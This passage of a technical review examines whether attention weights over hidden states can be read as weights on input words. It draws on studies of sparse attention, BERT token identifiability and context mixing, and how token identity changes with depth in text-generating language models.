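| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In every row, attention agrees better with the importance of states than with that of words, as we would expect if the encoder mixes words. Leave-one-out scores show the same pattern for the BiLSTMs but not for the transformers. In the IMDB transformer with softmax, for example, τ-b was 0.20 for words and 0.10 for states.

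The values near 0.98 come mostly from the zeros. By Martins and Astudillo's formula for the derivatives, a small change in a score below the threshold changes no weight. A BiLSTM state with zero weight therefore also has zero gradient, so attention and gradients automatically both rank it below any state with a positive weight and a non-zero gradient. If 13 of 179 positions had positive weights, τ-b would average 0.97 even if the two rankings put those 13 in random order.

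For words, the zeros have the opposite effect. A word at a position with zero weight can still influence the output through other states, so its importance is usually not zero. Attention then leaves most pairs of words tied while the importance scores rank them. With 13 positive weights among 179, attention ranks only 2,236 of the 15,931 pairs. Even if it ranked all of those correctly, τ-b could be no higher than

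√(2,236 / 15,931) = 0.37

Thirteen is a realistic number of positive weights. Treviso and Martins (*The Explanation Game*, 2020) found that sparsemax gave a positive weight to an average of 12.9 words per IMDB review in a similar recurrent classifier. If Meister and colleagues' BiLSTM was about as sparse, its τ-b of 0.31 was close to the maximum possible. For a 20-word sentence with three positive weights, the maximum is 0.53, which may help explain why τ-b could rise on SST.

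Meister and colleagues also varied λ on IMDB and found that agreement with word importance fell as λ rose. They suggest that sparse weights may be less faithful explanations. But agreement would tend to fall even if attention still found the most important words, because each additional zero lowers the maximum possible agreement. Replacing softmax with sparsemax lowered agreement with word importance in only four of the six gradient comparisons and three of the six leave-one-out comparisons. A survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), repeats the finding without these exceptions.

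### A conclusion with the wrong sign

To test the original hope more directly, Meister and colleagues examined whether importance becomes concentrated on a few words. They computed the normalized entropy of the words' gradient importance for the prediction, then correlated it with λ.

| Model | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

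All six correlations are negative, so the entropy tends to fall as λ rises. A larger λ means more sparsity, as Meister and colleagues correctly state, so the correlations suggest that sparser attention goes with importance concentrated on *fewer* words. Yet Meister and colleagues conclude from these correlations that entropy increases with sparsity. The conference version of their paper and the longer version with an appendix contain the same definition, correlations and conclusion.

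Part of the confusion might come from an error in the paper by Laha and colleagues that introduced sparsegen. One sentence says that the weights become uniform as λ approaches 1 and that all the weight goes to the highest score as λ goes to minus infinity, but their own formula gives the opposite. If Meister and colleagues had run their experiments with λ reversed, their conclusion about entropy would be right.

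Their other results make this unlikely. On IMDB, sparsemax agreed less with the words' gradients than softmax did, and this comparison doesn't involve λ. Agreement also fell as λ rose, which is consistent with the sparsemax result if a larger λ means sparser attention. The sentence about entropy is therefore probably wrong, although a sign error in the table would also explain the mismatch.

The correlations show the direction of the change but not its size. Meister and colleagues report that the entropy of word importance remained quite high in all models and settings. This means their main finding still holds, that even sparse attention did not reduce the influential words to a small set. However, the printed correlations don't support the claim that sparsity spreads importance over more words.

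### Guessing the decision from the attended words

Meister and colleagues mention in a footnote that Treviso and Martins had found sparse attention helpful. Treviso and Martins treated an explanation as a message. An explainer picks a few words from the text and passes them, without their order, to a linear classifier, which predicts the original model's decision. The explanation succeeds if the prediction matches that decision, whether or not the decision was correct. Treviso and Martins also ran the test on 200 IMDB reviews with people making the predictions.

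The table shows the percentage of correct guesses when the explainer picked the words with the highest scores.

| Choice of words | SST, 5 words | IMDB, 10 words | Yelp, 10 words | IMDB, 5 words, human guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.4 | 67.3 | 58.3 | |
| Gradient times embedding | 79.4 | 86.3 | 70.5 | 73.5 |
| Softmax attention | 84.2 | 93.1 | 81.0 | 89.3 |
| Sparsemax attention | 85.2 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 89.0 |

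This is good evidence that attention finds informative words even though the models compute it over recurrent states. The linear classifier could have learned a code from the choice of words, like the codes in the experiments on leaked labels. The human guessers are less likely to have relied on such a code, because they had no training on the messages.

The evidence that sparse attention does better is weak. The sparsemax and softmax scores explain different classifiers, and Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier. Human guessers did about equally well with either on IMDB. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they guessed correctly 72.0% of the time with four words from softmax attention and 68.3% with four from sparsemax.

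These results are compatible with Meister and colleagues' main finding, because a few attended words can be enough to guess a decision even if many other words influenced it.

The poor result for gradients also matters for Meister and colleagues' experiments, which use gradients to judge attention. Treviso and Martins suggest that the words for which a small change affects the output most are not necessarily the most informative. Treviso and Martins' gradient score multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding, so the criticism doesn't fully apply to a gradient norm.

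### Sparse attention in every layer of a language model

Sparse attention in a BiLSTM leaves the recurrent connections between words in place, but making attention sparse in every layer of a transformer also restricts how information mixes between positions. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this to two trained language models. They gave each connection between positions a gate that either keeps the attention weight or sets it to zero. Further training reduced the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value.

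GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 before. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its target loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25 before. On average, a head in the sparse GPT-2 used far fewer than one connection per token. Draye and colleagues needed 9 attention heads in the sparse model, compared with 61 in the original, to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer in a copying task. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists interpretable attention patterns as the gain from such training and the need to fine-tune a trained model as its main limitation.

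These patterns still connect positions. Draye and colleagues examined how the sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five heads carried most of the effect of features related to "large" directly from that word's position to the last one. In the original model, it took more than forty. But the key vectors these five heads used at "large" depended on features related to both "opposite" and "large". Information from "opposite" had already entered the state at "large", so a reader who traced only the five connections would miss it.

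Having so few connections should make them much easier to trace back through the earlier layers than in an ordinary model. Draye and colleagues used this sparsity to find smaller circuits, not to measure how many input words matter to a prediction. They caution against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of what a model does.

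## How much of the original word survives inside BERT

BERT is a transformer that Google trained to fill in hidden words and released in 2018. Its base version has twelve layers, and in each layer every position can draw on every other. After the last layer, a linear map can still identify which word of the text was at a given position 93% of the time. Yet that word typically accounts for only about a tenth of the sensitivity of the hidden state there to the input. Brunner and colleagues reported both findings in 2019. The first seems to support reading an attention weight on a position as a weight on its word, while the second seems to undermine that reading. The findings are compatible because a state can hold enough information about a word to identify it and still consist mostly of other information.

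### Picking the word out of its own text

Write h_i^l for the hidden state at position i after layer l. Brunner and colleagues call the state identifiable if some function maps it back to the input token at that position. Nobody can try every function, so they built one from two steps:

c_l(h) = NN(g_l(h))

The map g_l turns a state from layer l into a guess at the input vector. NN then picks the input vector from the same text that is nearest to that guess. The token identifiability rate is the percentage of positions where this procedure picks the correct vector.

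The texts were 408 pairs of sentences from a paraphrase dataset, containing 21,723 tokens. Brunner and colleagues report an average length of 58 tokens, but their totals give 53. A random guess among 58 tokens would be right 1.7% of the time. They trained a separate map for each layer on 70% of the data, used 15% to decide when to stop training, and tested each map on the rest. They never split a text between training and testing, so the maps couldn't succeed by memorizing the test sentences.

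As a baseline, Brunner and colleagues compared each state directly with the input vectors, without the learned linear map. The states stayed close to their own inputs up to layer 4, and then the identification rate fell steadily with depth. The map recovered far more, including the 93% at the last layer, so most of the information about the word had survived in a form that direct comparison doesn't detect. Comparing angles also worked better than comparing distances, so they suspect that BERT encodes a word's identity mainly in the state's direction and less in its length.

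The form in which BERT encodes the original word changes across layers. The map from layer 1 dropped below a 70% rate when applied to layers 11 and 12. The map from layer 12 reached 94% on its own layer in this experiment, and its rate rose almost continuously when applied to earlier layers.

They also trained maps to recover the tokens one, two and three positions away. These worked much less well, and worse still at greater distances and depths. If BERT stored every word one position late, like the shifted encoder in the translation example, the map for the neighbouring token would have worked better than the map for the token itself.

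### How much of a state depends on its word

The lookup tells us whether a state contains enough to identify its word, but not what else the state contains. For that, Brunner and colleagues used the gradient-based contributions described earlier, a method they call Hidden Token Attribution. If we change the input vector x_i by a small amount Δ, the state at position j changes by roughly

J_ij Δ, where J_ij = ∂h_j^l / ∂x_i

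Both vectors have 768 components, so J_ij is a table of 768 by 768 rates of change. The contribution of token i to state j is the norm of this table, divided by the total over all tokens:

c_ij = ‖J_ij‖ / Σ_k ‖J_kj‖

For the first state in the earlier three-token example, the formula returns the mixing coefficients 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
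|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Up to layer 3, each position's own token was always the largest contributor. In layers 11 and 12, another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

The position's own token contributes 10.7%, and the other 89.3% is divided among more than fifty tokens. An equal share would be a little under 2%, so the token contributes about six times that. The ratio is smaller in short texts. Brunner and colleagues repeated the measurement on sentences averaging 11 tokens, where an equal share is about 9%, and found contributions only slightly larger than before. The token itself may therefore hardly stand out in the last layers of a short sentence.

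In the later layers, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept more of their own input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns did.

Most of the mixing is local. At every layer examined, the nearest neighbours contributed more than distant tokens, although tokens more than ten positions away contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. Nothing in the architecture favours neighbours, so BERT must have learned this from its training text. This local mixing makes it less misleading to read a weight on a position as a weight on its word, since much of the information at that position comes from nearby words.

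One exception that matters for classifiers is the marker BERT adds to the start of every input, because a classifier built on BERT usually uses the marker's final state to make its prediction. In these sentence pairs, the marker's state drew most heavily on tokens around the boundary between the two sentences, some thirty positions away. The states at ordinary words can also draw on distant tokens. One text states twice, in different words, that a pie business doesn't fit a company's growth strategy. The state at "fit" drew first on its neighbours, and in later layers on "strategy" and the word in the second sentence that means the same as "fit".

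### Recoverable without being dominant

A small calculation shows how a state can be mostly context and still lie nearest to its own word. Suppose a text has 58 tokens whose input vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Build a state from 10.7% of its own token and an equal share of each of the other 57, which is 1.57% apiece. The length of this state is

√(0.107² + 57 × 0.0157²) = 0.16

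The cosine between the state and an input vector is that vector's share divided by the state's length. This gives 0.107 / 0.16 = 0.67 for the state's own token and 0.0157 / 0.16 = 0.10 for each of the others. The lookup easily picks the right token, although 89% of the mixture came from other tokens. With the rest spread evenly, any share above 1/58, or 1.7%, would be enough to pick the right token.

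This doesn't cover the positions where another token contributes more. If a neighbour contributed 15% in the same example, its cosine would be 0.72 and the word's own would be 0.51, so a direct lookup would pick the neighbour. In BERT's last layer, another token contributes more at 30% of positions, but the lookup with a learned map fails at only 7%. So for at least 23% of positions, the map finds the right word even though another token contributes more.

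A learned map can do this if the state keeps the word and its context in different directions. Let "good" be (1, 0) and "not" be (0, 1), and suppose that the state at "good" in "not good" has four components:

h = (0.2, 0, 0, 0.8)

In the hidden state (0.2, 0, 0, 0.8), the first two components hold a faint copy of "good", which contributes 20%, and the last two hold a strong copy of "not". A linear map that keeps only the first two components gives (0.2, 0), which points exactly at "good", and one that keeps only the last two gives (0, 0.8), which points exactly at "not". Both words are perfectly recoverable, even though "not" contributes four times as much as "good".

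The same picture could explain how the maps transferred between layers. In an early layer, the components for context are nearly empty, so a map trained there doesn't learn to ignore them and makes errors in later layers, where they hold more. A map trained on the last layer has learned to discard them, which does no harm in earlier layers. Brunner and colleagues don't test this explanation. They do note that layer 12 behaves differently from the others, since even the map from layer 11 transfers to it badly. They attribute this to BERT's second training task, deciding whether one sentence follows another, which uses only the marker's state in the last layer.

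Recovery lets us label positions in a drawing of attention with their input words, because at most positions in BERT the hidden state still holds enough information to identify the word. Brunner and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, but they immediately ask whether being able to identify the word from the state is enough to equate the two.

Being able to recover a word from a state doesn't justify reading the attention weight on that state as the word's importance. If an attention head puts a weight of 0.5 on the four-component state and passes on all of it, "good" receives 0.1 and "not" receives 0.4. The label "good" is correct, but taking 0.5 as the weight on "good" overstates it by a factor of five. More than one word can also be recoverable from the same state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in text generators the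 last state almost surely differs for every different prompt, so in principle that state identifies all the words before it.

Even when a word contributes little to the hidden state at its position, a head's attention to that position may still be attention to the word. Before a head adds up the states, it applies its own linear map to them, which in BERT reduces 768 components to 64. In our example, a head that kept only the first two components would carry "good" and nothing of "not". Its weight would then be a weight on "good", even though "good" contributed just 20% of the state. Checking for this requires measuring contributions to the output of the individual head, as *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) later did.

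### What makes the lookup easy

The 93% depends partly on how few candidates there are. A hidden state that preserved only the rough meaning of its word, such as shame, could still be enough to identify "ashamed" among 58 tokens, because a short text rarely contains "embarrassed" as well. Identifying "ashamed" among the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary would require distinguishing it from every near-synonym.

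*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) tried that harder lookup, comparing states directly with the vocabulary without a learned map, on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In one review, "ashamed" remained the closest entry to its own state through layer 9, ahead of "embarrassed" and "shame". It was second at layer 10 and out of the top five by layer 11. At the last layer, many positions in the review were closest to unrelated words such as "scenery" and "planned".

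This is one word in one review, but it shows that a state can keep the exact word through most of the network. The collapse at the end is consistent with the results of Brunner and colleagues, whose direct comparison also got worse with depth. The classifier needed only the marker's state at the last layer, so its training did nothing to keep the other final states near their words. Conti and colleagues caution that a state we can trace to its token doesn't necessarily represent the same information as that token.

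Position information also makes the lookup easier. Each of BERT's input vectors is the sum of a token vector, a position vector, and a vector for the sentence the token belongs to, and Brunner and colleagues use the whole sum as the target. If a hidden state contained no information about its original word but still encoded that it was at position 17, a map could turn it into the vector for position 17, and the nearest input vector would probably be the right one. The lookup's success rate could therefore be high even if the hidden states retained nothing about the original words.

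Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) measured how much BERT's states reveal about position in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*. A linear classifier could read the position almost perfectly from the lowest three layers, but much of this information gradually disappeared in higher layers. Position alone could therefore explain a high rate of token identification in the early layers. Brunner and colleagues cite similar evidence to argue, reasonably, that BERT can't be relying only on position in later layers. But partial information about the position and partial information about the word can together identify a token when neither would be enough alone. Their experiment doesn't separate the two, as a map trained to recover only the token's part of the input would have.

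Including position also makes the task harder in one respect. Many words occur in both sentences of a paraphrase pair, and the two copies of "pie", for example, have the same token vector. The lookup can find the right copy only by using position, sentence or context. Some of the 7% of errors may be matches to the right word in the wrong sentence.

### Kept from the input or rebuilt from context

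Recovering a word at the last layer doesn't prove that it survived the layers in between. BERT's training selects 15% of tokens for prediction, replaces most of them with a mask symbol and some with a random word, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model must predict the original word from the final state at each selected position. The input doesn't show which visible words were selected, so training pushes the model to make every final state reveal the word that belongs there. The model could do this by carrying the word forward from the input or by inferring it again from the surrounding text.

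*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compares six-layer transformers of identical design trained to translate, to predict the next word, or to fill in masked words as BERT does. At each layer, it estimates the mutual information between the states and the input tokens, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the token. Most of this information survived to the top of the translation encoder, but in the model for masked words it fell over the lower layers and then recovered in the top two. Voita et al. infer that the recovered information came from other tokens.

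If BERT rebuilds words in this way, the label on a position may be right even though part of the information identifying the word came from its neighbours. In "the cat sat on the mat", the final state at "sat" might identify that word largely because "cat" and "mat" make it likely.

The dip could also mean that the word stopped dominating the states in the middle layers but was still present in them. To estimate the information, Voita and colleagues grouped the states into 10,000 clusters and checked how well the clusters predicted the tokens. They also checked whether a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word. Both methods detect a word that dominates the state, but can miss one that occupies only a few directions. In the four-component example, states at "good" would cluster by the preceding word, though a linear map could recover "good" from all of them. Brunner and colleagues'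 learned maps, which can recover a word from only a few directions, showed a decline with depth and no comparable recovery.

### Information that BERT may not use

A trained map can find information that the model ignores, as did the classifier that recovered erased values from a language model's stored vectors. The map for one layer has 768 × 768 coefficients, about 590,000, and is trained to find the word wherever the state holds it. BERT's later layers need not use the same part of the state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the same objection to all probes, which are classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a model's states. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites work reporting that probes can recover grammatical properties that the model's task never required.

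*Amnesic Probing* introduced a more demanding test, which removes the information from the states and measures how much worse the model performs. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the test in four steps.

1. Check that the states contain the information.
2. Remove it and see whether the model's predictions get worse.
3. Check that they get worse by more than after removing the same amount of random information.
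4. Add the information back and see whether performance returns.

Brunner and colleagues' lookup tests only the first step. The third step would be especially important for words, because telling thousands of words apart probably takes many directions in the hidden state, and removing that many would damage the model regardless of what they encoded.

Even a word that passed all four steps might not dominate the hidden state at its position. BERT could depend on both the identity of "good" and the information about "not" stored in the same state. The removal test would show that "good" matters, but an attention weight on that position would still cover the information about both words.

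### Why measures of mixing disagree

Like any plain gradient, the gradient measure describes only sensitivity to small changes. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that it therefore leaves out the effect of the input vector itself, and finds gradients unsuitable for analysing single layers. Still, the gradients are evidently not arbitrary, because Pascual and colleagues compared them with attention inside individual heads, where the weights do describe what goes in, and found correlations above 0.85 in 90% of heads.

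Other measures give very different figures for the same model. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their earlier work on vector lengths to everything in a layer except the feed-forward step. They split the output at each position into a part that comes from other positions and a part that comes from the position itself, mostly through the residual connection. The mixing ratio is

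r = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖)

In BERT-base, other positions contributed an average of 18.8% of a position's output vector. Calculating this share from attention weights alone gives 97.1%, because a head gives little weight to the position it is computing. The residual connection accounts for most of the difference, because the vector it carries forward is much longer than the one attention adds.

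The 18.8% ratio is far below the 69.4% attributed to other tokens by a gradient measure after the first layer. One reason is that the ratio describes an average layer and measures only what that layer adds to states that already hold context from earlier layers. Kobayashi and colleagues describe BERT as mixing little by little, and small amounts build up. If each layer kept 81.2% of a position's own content and these shares multiplied, 0.812¹², or about 8%, would remain after twelve layers. Ratios of lengths don't multiply exactly like this, but the result is of the same order as the gradient measure's 10.7%.

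That can't explain the gap after one layer. Much of it could come from how the two measures add up contributions. Suppose a position's own part has length 1, and each of 57 other tokens adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.031. Their combined length is 0.031 × √57, or 0.23, so the mixing ratio is 0.23 / 1.23 = 19%. Hidden Token Attribution instead measures the size of each token's effect separately and adds the sizes. The other tokens now total 57 × 0.031 = 1.77, so the position's own share is 1 / 2.77 = 36% and the context's share is 64%, compared with 19% under the mixing ratio.

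The length of the combined vector is the natural choice for judging how far context has moved a state. Shading words by attention means dividing a weight among individual tokens, so each token needs its own share, as in Brunner and colleagues' measure. But many tiny contributions that partly cancel can make the share of the position's own token understate its effect on the state. Their gradients also include the feed-forward step and the effect of tokens on the attention weights, both of which Kobayashi and colleagues leave out.

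Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, found an even smaller remnant of the original input. They wrote each BERT state e as an exact sum of four terms: the rescaled input vector, everything the attention heads had added, everything the feed-forward steps had added, and constant offsets. They measured the importance of a term t by

μ = (e · t) / ‖e‖²

so that the four values add up to 1. The input term dominated at first but fell to 0.045 at the last layer. The feed-forward term was at 0.4 or above in most layers, and the attention term never averaged more than 0.3.

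The figure of 0.045 covers only the input vector that the residual connections carried through unaltered. The other 95.5% of a final state includes what BERT computed from the word itself, as well as context. The feed-forward steps work on one position at a time, and what they add at "strategy" depends partly on the word "strategy". Attention can also draw on its own position.

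## Token identity in the deep layers of text-generating language models

BERT's training rewards final states that reveal the word at their position, and a linear map can recover that word 93% of the time. A text generator learns to predict the next word instead, so between the first layer and the last, its state at "chord" has to change from a representation of "chord" into a guess at the next word. In one well-studied model, this happens about two thirds of the way up. Above that depth, an attention weight on a position is hard to interpret as a weight on the word there, although there is a proof that the state still determines that word and every word before it.

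### From the current word to the next

In a text generator, the state at position t starts as the embedding of x_t and can depend only on x_1 to x_t. After the last layer, the model scores the state against a vector for each vocabulary item, and the training loss depends only on the probability these scores give to x_{t+1}. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tension between the residual connections, which preserve the current token, and the training target, which is the next token.

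Voita and colleagues point out that a hidden state in a language model has two uses. It helps predict the next token, and it supplies information to later positions that attend to it. The second use is still a reason to keep the current token, x_t, in the middle layers. After the last layer, no attention head reads the state, so training rewards keeping x_t only as far as x_t helps predict x_{t+1}.

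This shift is different from mixing. The state at position one depends on x_1 alone, because there is nothing earlier to mix in, yet by the last layer it is a prediction of x_2. A weight on that state would still be a weight on information from x_1, but the state might no longer resemble x_1 at all. A state that resembles the next word holds a prediction made from the words so far, not information from the actual next word.

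In 2019, Voita and colleagues found that in a small transformer trained to predict the next word, information about the input token decreased from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token increased. Their similarly small translation encoder kept most of its information about the input, probably because it had no next word to predict. The difference may also have arisen because the encoder could see the whole sentence, while the language model could not.

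### Decoding the states of Gemma 2

Many language models use one table of vectors both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. The entry nearest to a hidden state can therefore be either the current word or the predicted one. Lys and colleagues looked up the nearest entry at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model. The table below shows their results at four positions in a Wikipedia sentence about the Fourier transform that contains the phrase "musical chord into the intensities of its constituent pitches".

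| Layers | At "musical" | At "chord" | At "intensities" | At "its" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | intensities, myself | its |
| 7–9 | musical | chord | itself | its |
| 14–17 | musical | itself | itself | number signs, "feveral" |
| 18–20 | musical | into | itself, of | constituent |
| 21–26 | instrument | into | of | constituent, component |

Positions do not all switch from the current word to a predicted next word at the same layer. At "chord", the state decodes to "chord" in the early layers, to an unrelated word in the middle layers, and to the next word, "into", from layer 18. If we shaded the sentence by layer 20's attention weights, dark shading on "chord" would therefore show attention to a state whose nearest word is "into". At "musical", the state decodes to "musical" through layer 20 and then to "instrument", a plausible but incorrect prediction of the next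 word.

Lys and colleagues counted how often the current or next token was among the five entries nearest to a hidden state, across 1,000 sequences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The switch from the current token to the next came around layer 17. In the layers before that, many states matched neither token.

They also measured where each state lies on the line from the current token's embedding, at 0, to the next token's, at 1. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar transition at other depths. On this measure, if the two embeddings are perpendicular and equal in length, a state that mixes them equally scores 0.5, and so does a state that contains neither. A smooth rise from 0 to 1 could therefore hide the stretch in the middle where the state resembles no relevant word, which the nearest-entry test reveals.

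It is unclear whether the leftover current word interferes with prediction. Lys and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters and weakened the residual path in one layer at a time. If the current word interfered after the switch, weakening a late layer should have helped most, but the best single choice was the first layer. A version that learned where to weaken the path settled on the last layer and raised the score on LAMBADA, a word-prediction benchmark, from 32.99 to 33.52. Such small gains at opposite ends of the network are weak evidence about interference, and the evidence for the switch itself doesn't depend on them.

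### Training a probe to find the word

A lookup can only find a word that the state still represents in the way the embedding table does. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe for each layer instead:

z = W h + b

Here h is the state at a position, W is a square matrix and b is a vector. The probe scores every vocabulary item v by the cosine between z and the input embedding of v, and training adjusts W and b to give the token at that position the highest score. W starts as the identity matrix, so the probe matches a direct lookup before training, and a weak penalty discourages unnecessary changes to W. The training data were up to 3,000 windows of 50 tokens from WikiText. The models were Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, and two embedding models trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

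The probes identified the current token easily in the first layers. Their accuracy then fell to a low around the middle of the network, recovered partly in later layers, and fell again near the end. We would expect the last fall, given the training target, but the low in the middle is harder to explain. A similar low appeared in one of the embedding models, a version of Gemma 3 altered so that every position can attend to every other. The causal mask therefore can't be the whole cause, though the altered model may have inherited the low from the original.

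Word meaning does not seem to become easier to identify in the middle layers as the exact word becomes harder to identify. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with probes for word senses, such as whether "bank" means a river bank or a business. In Gemma 3, the accuracy of these probes also dipped at intermediate depths. The researchers also compared whole sentences. "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" should be closer to a paraphrase than to the same sentence with "closed" in place of "open". Such comparisons failed most often in the same middle layers, because the shared wording outweighed the difference in meaning. The words still shaped the states there, even though a linear probe had more trouble identifying them.

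Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to name the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked". On English text, the accuracy of linear probes started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined with depth, more slowly in the larger text generators than in BERT. They report no valley followed by a recovery. Their task differs from that of Rizwan and colleagues, whose probes had to choose from the whole vocabulary. Rizwan and colleagues' probes also had at most 150,000 training positions for a matrix with millions of entries, so a word that was only harder to learn to read would look partly lost. The overall decline is better established than the valley.

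Two of Li and Subramani's other results fit the account of the shift. In the middle layers, probes on the full state were right about 60% to 90% of the time, while probes on what the attention heads had just added were right only 20% to 40% of the time, so the current word survives mainly because the residual path carries it. In saved copies of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, probe accuracy tended to be highest early and to decline as training went on, which shows that the models learn to move away from the current word.

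Li and Subramani also ran a control in which they gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probes did about as well on these labels as on the real ones, so Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations explain most of the early accuracy. This is a fair objection to any claim that the states group "walk" with "walked". It is a weaker objection here because we are asking whether the state lets a probe tell "walked" apart from other words, and a probe must do that to get the random label of "walked" right.

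### How both readings can be right

In the upper layers, the lookup mostly returns the next word, while Rizwan and colleagues' probes become somewhat better at identifying the current one. These results come from different versions of Gemma and Llama, so they may not be comparable. But the two methods can give different answers even for the same vector.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found many neurons that respond to a particular token. In over 80% of them, the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state points away from the token that triggers it. Later updates therefore subtract the current token, rather than merely burying it, while they add candidates for the next one.

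Suppose it subtracts a little too much. Let all embeddings have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, and let the state be

h = −0.3 e_current + 0.9 e_next

The lookup compares h with every embedding. The next word scores 0.9, unrelated words score 0 and the current word scores −0.3, which puts it last in the entire vocabulary. Now take a probe with W = −1 times the identity matrix. It reverses the signs, so the current word scores 0.3, unrelated words 0 and the next word −0.9. The probe names the current word correctly at every position whose state has this form, and the lookup names the next word correctly at every one of them. (Real embeddings are not perpendicular, and nobody has shown that trained probes work by reversing signs.)

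A head that attends to such a state could pass on the next word, the current word with its sign reversed, or something else, depending on the head's linear map. We can't determine which from either the lookup or the probe.

### Words made of several tokens

Information about the current token fades much earlier when that token ends a multi-token word or name. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into four tokens, the last of which is "astern", and a state that represented "astern" would be of little use. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on single hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next one. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell gradually with depth as accuracy for the next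 token rose. At the last token of a name like "Star Wars" or of a split word, accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell sharply within the early layers. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of such names.

Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It split words that normally form a single token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the state at "ts" came to resemble the input embedding of "cats". It used input embeddings because the output vectors are better suited to showing what the model is about to predict. The share of words that showed this resemblance rose after layer 4, peaked at layers 16 and 17, and then dropped.

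An attention weight on the hidden state at "Wars" is therefore best read as a weight on "Star Wars", and one on the state at "astern" as a weight on "northeastern". In both cases the information comes from several tokens, but shading whole words and names would still be roughly accurate. Shading individual tokens would credit "astern" with the importance of the whole word.

### Swapping one token for a near-synonym

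A different approach is to change one token and see how far the hidden states move. Conti and colleagues replaced tokens in 500 film reviews with their nearest neighbours in the embedding table and measured the distance between the old and new states. Among the replacements that changed the embeddings least, the distance grew with each layer except the last. They take this as a sign that information from the input becomes increasingly mixed.

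The distances alone don't establish that, because if all states grow longer with depth, the distance between two of them grows too, even if their directions stay the same. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found this pattern in text generators from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. Distances between the states of different prompts tended to grow with depth, but they stayed roughly stable after he divided them by the typical length of states in each layer. Conti and colleagues' total also combines the change at the swapped position with the change everywhere else, and only the change elsewhere is mixing. In a text generator, the change at later positions alone would directly measure how far the token's influence has spread.

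### Different prompts, different states

Nikolaou and colleagues prove in four steps that different prompts almost surely lead to different last states, a property called injectivity. Their theorem is the strongest claim about what survives in deep layers.

1. Choose two different prompts s and s′ and consider the squared distance between their last states, ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², as a function of the model's parameters θ. Every part of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume.
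2. It is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ at some early token, one can choose parameters by hand so that an attention head at the last position looks almost only at that token, and the two states then differ.
3. Random starting parameters fall into a set without volume with probability zero. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameters but, outside exceptional cases that again have no volume, cannot flatten it. Training therefore doesn't move the model into the set where prompts collide.

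The theorem needs smooth activation functions such as GELU, a limit on prompt length, and step sizes between 0 and 1. It fails if two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding. Von Strauss adds that the argument that training preserves the property does not cover common training practices such as clipping large gradients and computing updates in low precision.

The theorem also assumes real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 components, which take up 65,536 bits when stored at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. Some of those prompts must therefore share a state, though nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody will ever type.

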